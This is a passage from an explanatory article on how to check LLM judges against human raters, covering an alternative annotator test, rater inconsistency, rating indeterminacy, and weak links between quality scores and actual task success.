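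Suppose three experts rate 100 replies for empathy. On 70 replies, the LLM's rating is at least as close to the other two experts' ratings as the first expert's is, and on 62, the first expert's is at least as close as the LLM's. The LLM's share must be clearly above 0.62 − 0.2 = 0.42, and 0.70 easily is. The LLM passes if it does the same against at least one of the other two experts.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of LLM and prompting method passed. That is encouraging, but it counts the best of many combinations, so an evaluator can't assume that any particular judge would pass. An LLM that passes may also be somewhat worse than an expert, because of the allowance.

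The test has another weakness on subjective questions. Suppose the three experts give a reply 4, 4 and 2 for empathy, and the LLM gives it a 3. If the evaluator measures closeness by the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference), the calculation for the first expert is:

LLM's distance from 4 and 2: √((1² + 1²) / 2) = 1

First expert's distance from 4 and 2: √((0² + 2²) / 2) = 1.41

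The LLM is closer to the other experts' scores than the first expert is. It also beats the second expert, who gave the same score as the first, and the third, whose 2 is two points away from the others' 4s, so it wins all three comparisons with a score that nobody gave. When people split into two groups, the test rewards a judge for scoring between them, even if the reply was either warm or cold depending on what the reader needed. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account.

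The test also needs enough items. *MP-Bench*, *T1-BENCH* and the study of emotionally difficult conversations met this requirement, with at least three raters and 60 items each, but *SocialPersona* had too few replies (30).

### How much is the human verdict worth?

The test takes people's judgements as its standard, but a person who sees the same two replies twice may not pick the same one both times. This limits how well any judge can do. Suppose a rater repeats their own verdict 80% of the time in two-way comparisons. If p is the chance of giving their usual verdict on each occasion, then

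p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives a p of 0.89. A judge that somehow knew this rater's usual verdict on every pair would still match only 89% of the verdicts that the rater actually gave. An evaluator can estimate the limit by quietly showing raters some pairs again a few days later.

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from theirs. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or GPT-4's explanation may have been persuasive. Either way, a disagreement with one person isn't always a mistake by the LLM judge.

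Sometimes more than one rating is correct. Reply B, for example, could get a 2 or a 3 on the empathy scale described earlier. A rater who sees the case for both still has to pick one number. If people tend to pick the higher number and the LLM tends to pick the lower one, their ratings of such replies will often differ even when their opinions are the same.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, suggest asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable instead of just one. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, LLM judges chosen for their agreement with people's single answers performed up to about 30% worse than those chosen using the fuller answers. The problem is smaller when the rubric settles most doubtful cases.

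Evaluators still need to check LLM judges against human opinion. In *ToolTurns*, GPT-4o-mini rated how realistic users' messages were on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages written by language models averaged about 0.76, while messages from an older set of dialogues written by people averaged 0.58. The human dialogues were shorter and had been written for a different test, but this explains only part of the gap.

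### Do higher quality scores mean that the user got help?

People and an LLM judge can also agree about a quality, but that quality may matter less than the evaluator thinks. Gholami and colleagues ranked nine assistants by a weighted average of five quality scores and again by how often they resolved the user's requests. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality but eighth for resolving requests, with a success rate of 56.3%. GLM-5.2 came seventh for quality and second for resolving requests, with a success rate of 67.9%.

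With nine assistants, a correlation of 0.23 is very uncertain, and leaving out GPT-5.4-mini alone raises it to 0.64. Ranking the assistants by their correctness scores alone gives a correlation of 0.60 with success, while ranking them by efficiency gives 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini did best on efficiency, and it used the tools less than any other assistant. In one conversation it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality while failing all three requests.

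The success rates are also imperfect because they came from another LLM judge. That judge had only the evidence from the current request, so it could wrongly fail an assistant for reusing information from an earlier lookup.

*T1-BENCH* measures success without an LLM judge, by checking whether the assistant used the right tools with the right details and got the correct results. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 4.38 out of 5 for helpfulness, but succeeded at least once in three attempts on only about 20% of the tasks. Across the 12 assistants, helpfulness and success have a rank correlation of about 0.5, calculated from the published figures. The check is strict, so an assistant can fail it and still be somewhat useful. But a customer who gets a friendly, coherent reply and no hotel booking may give a lower score than a rater who only reads the conversation.
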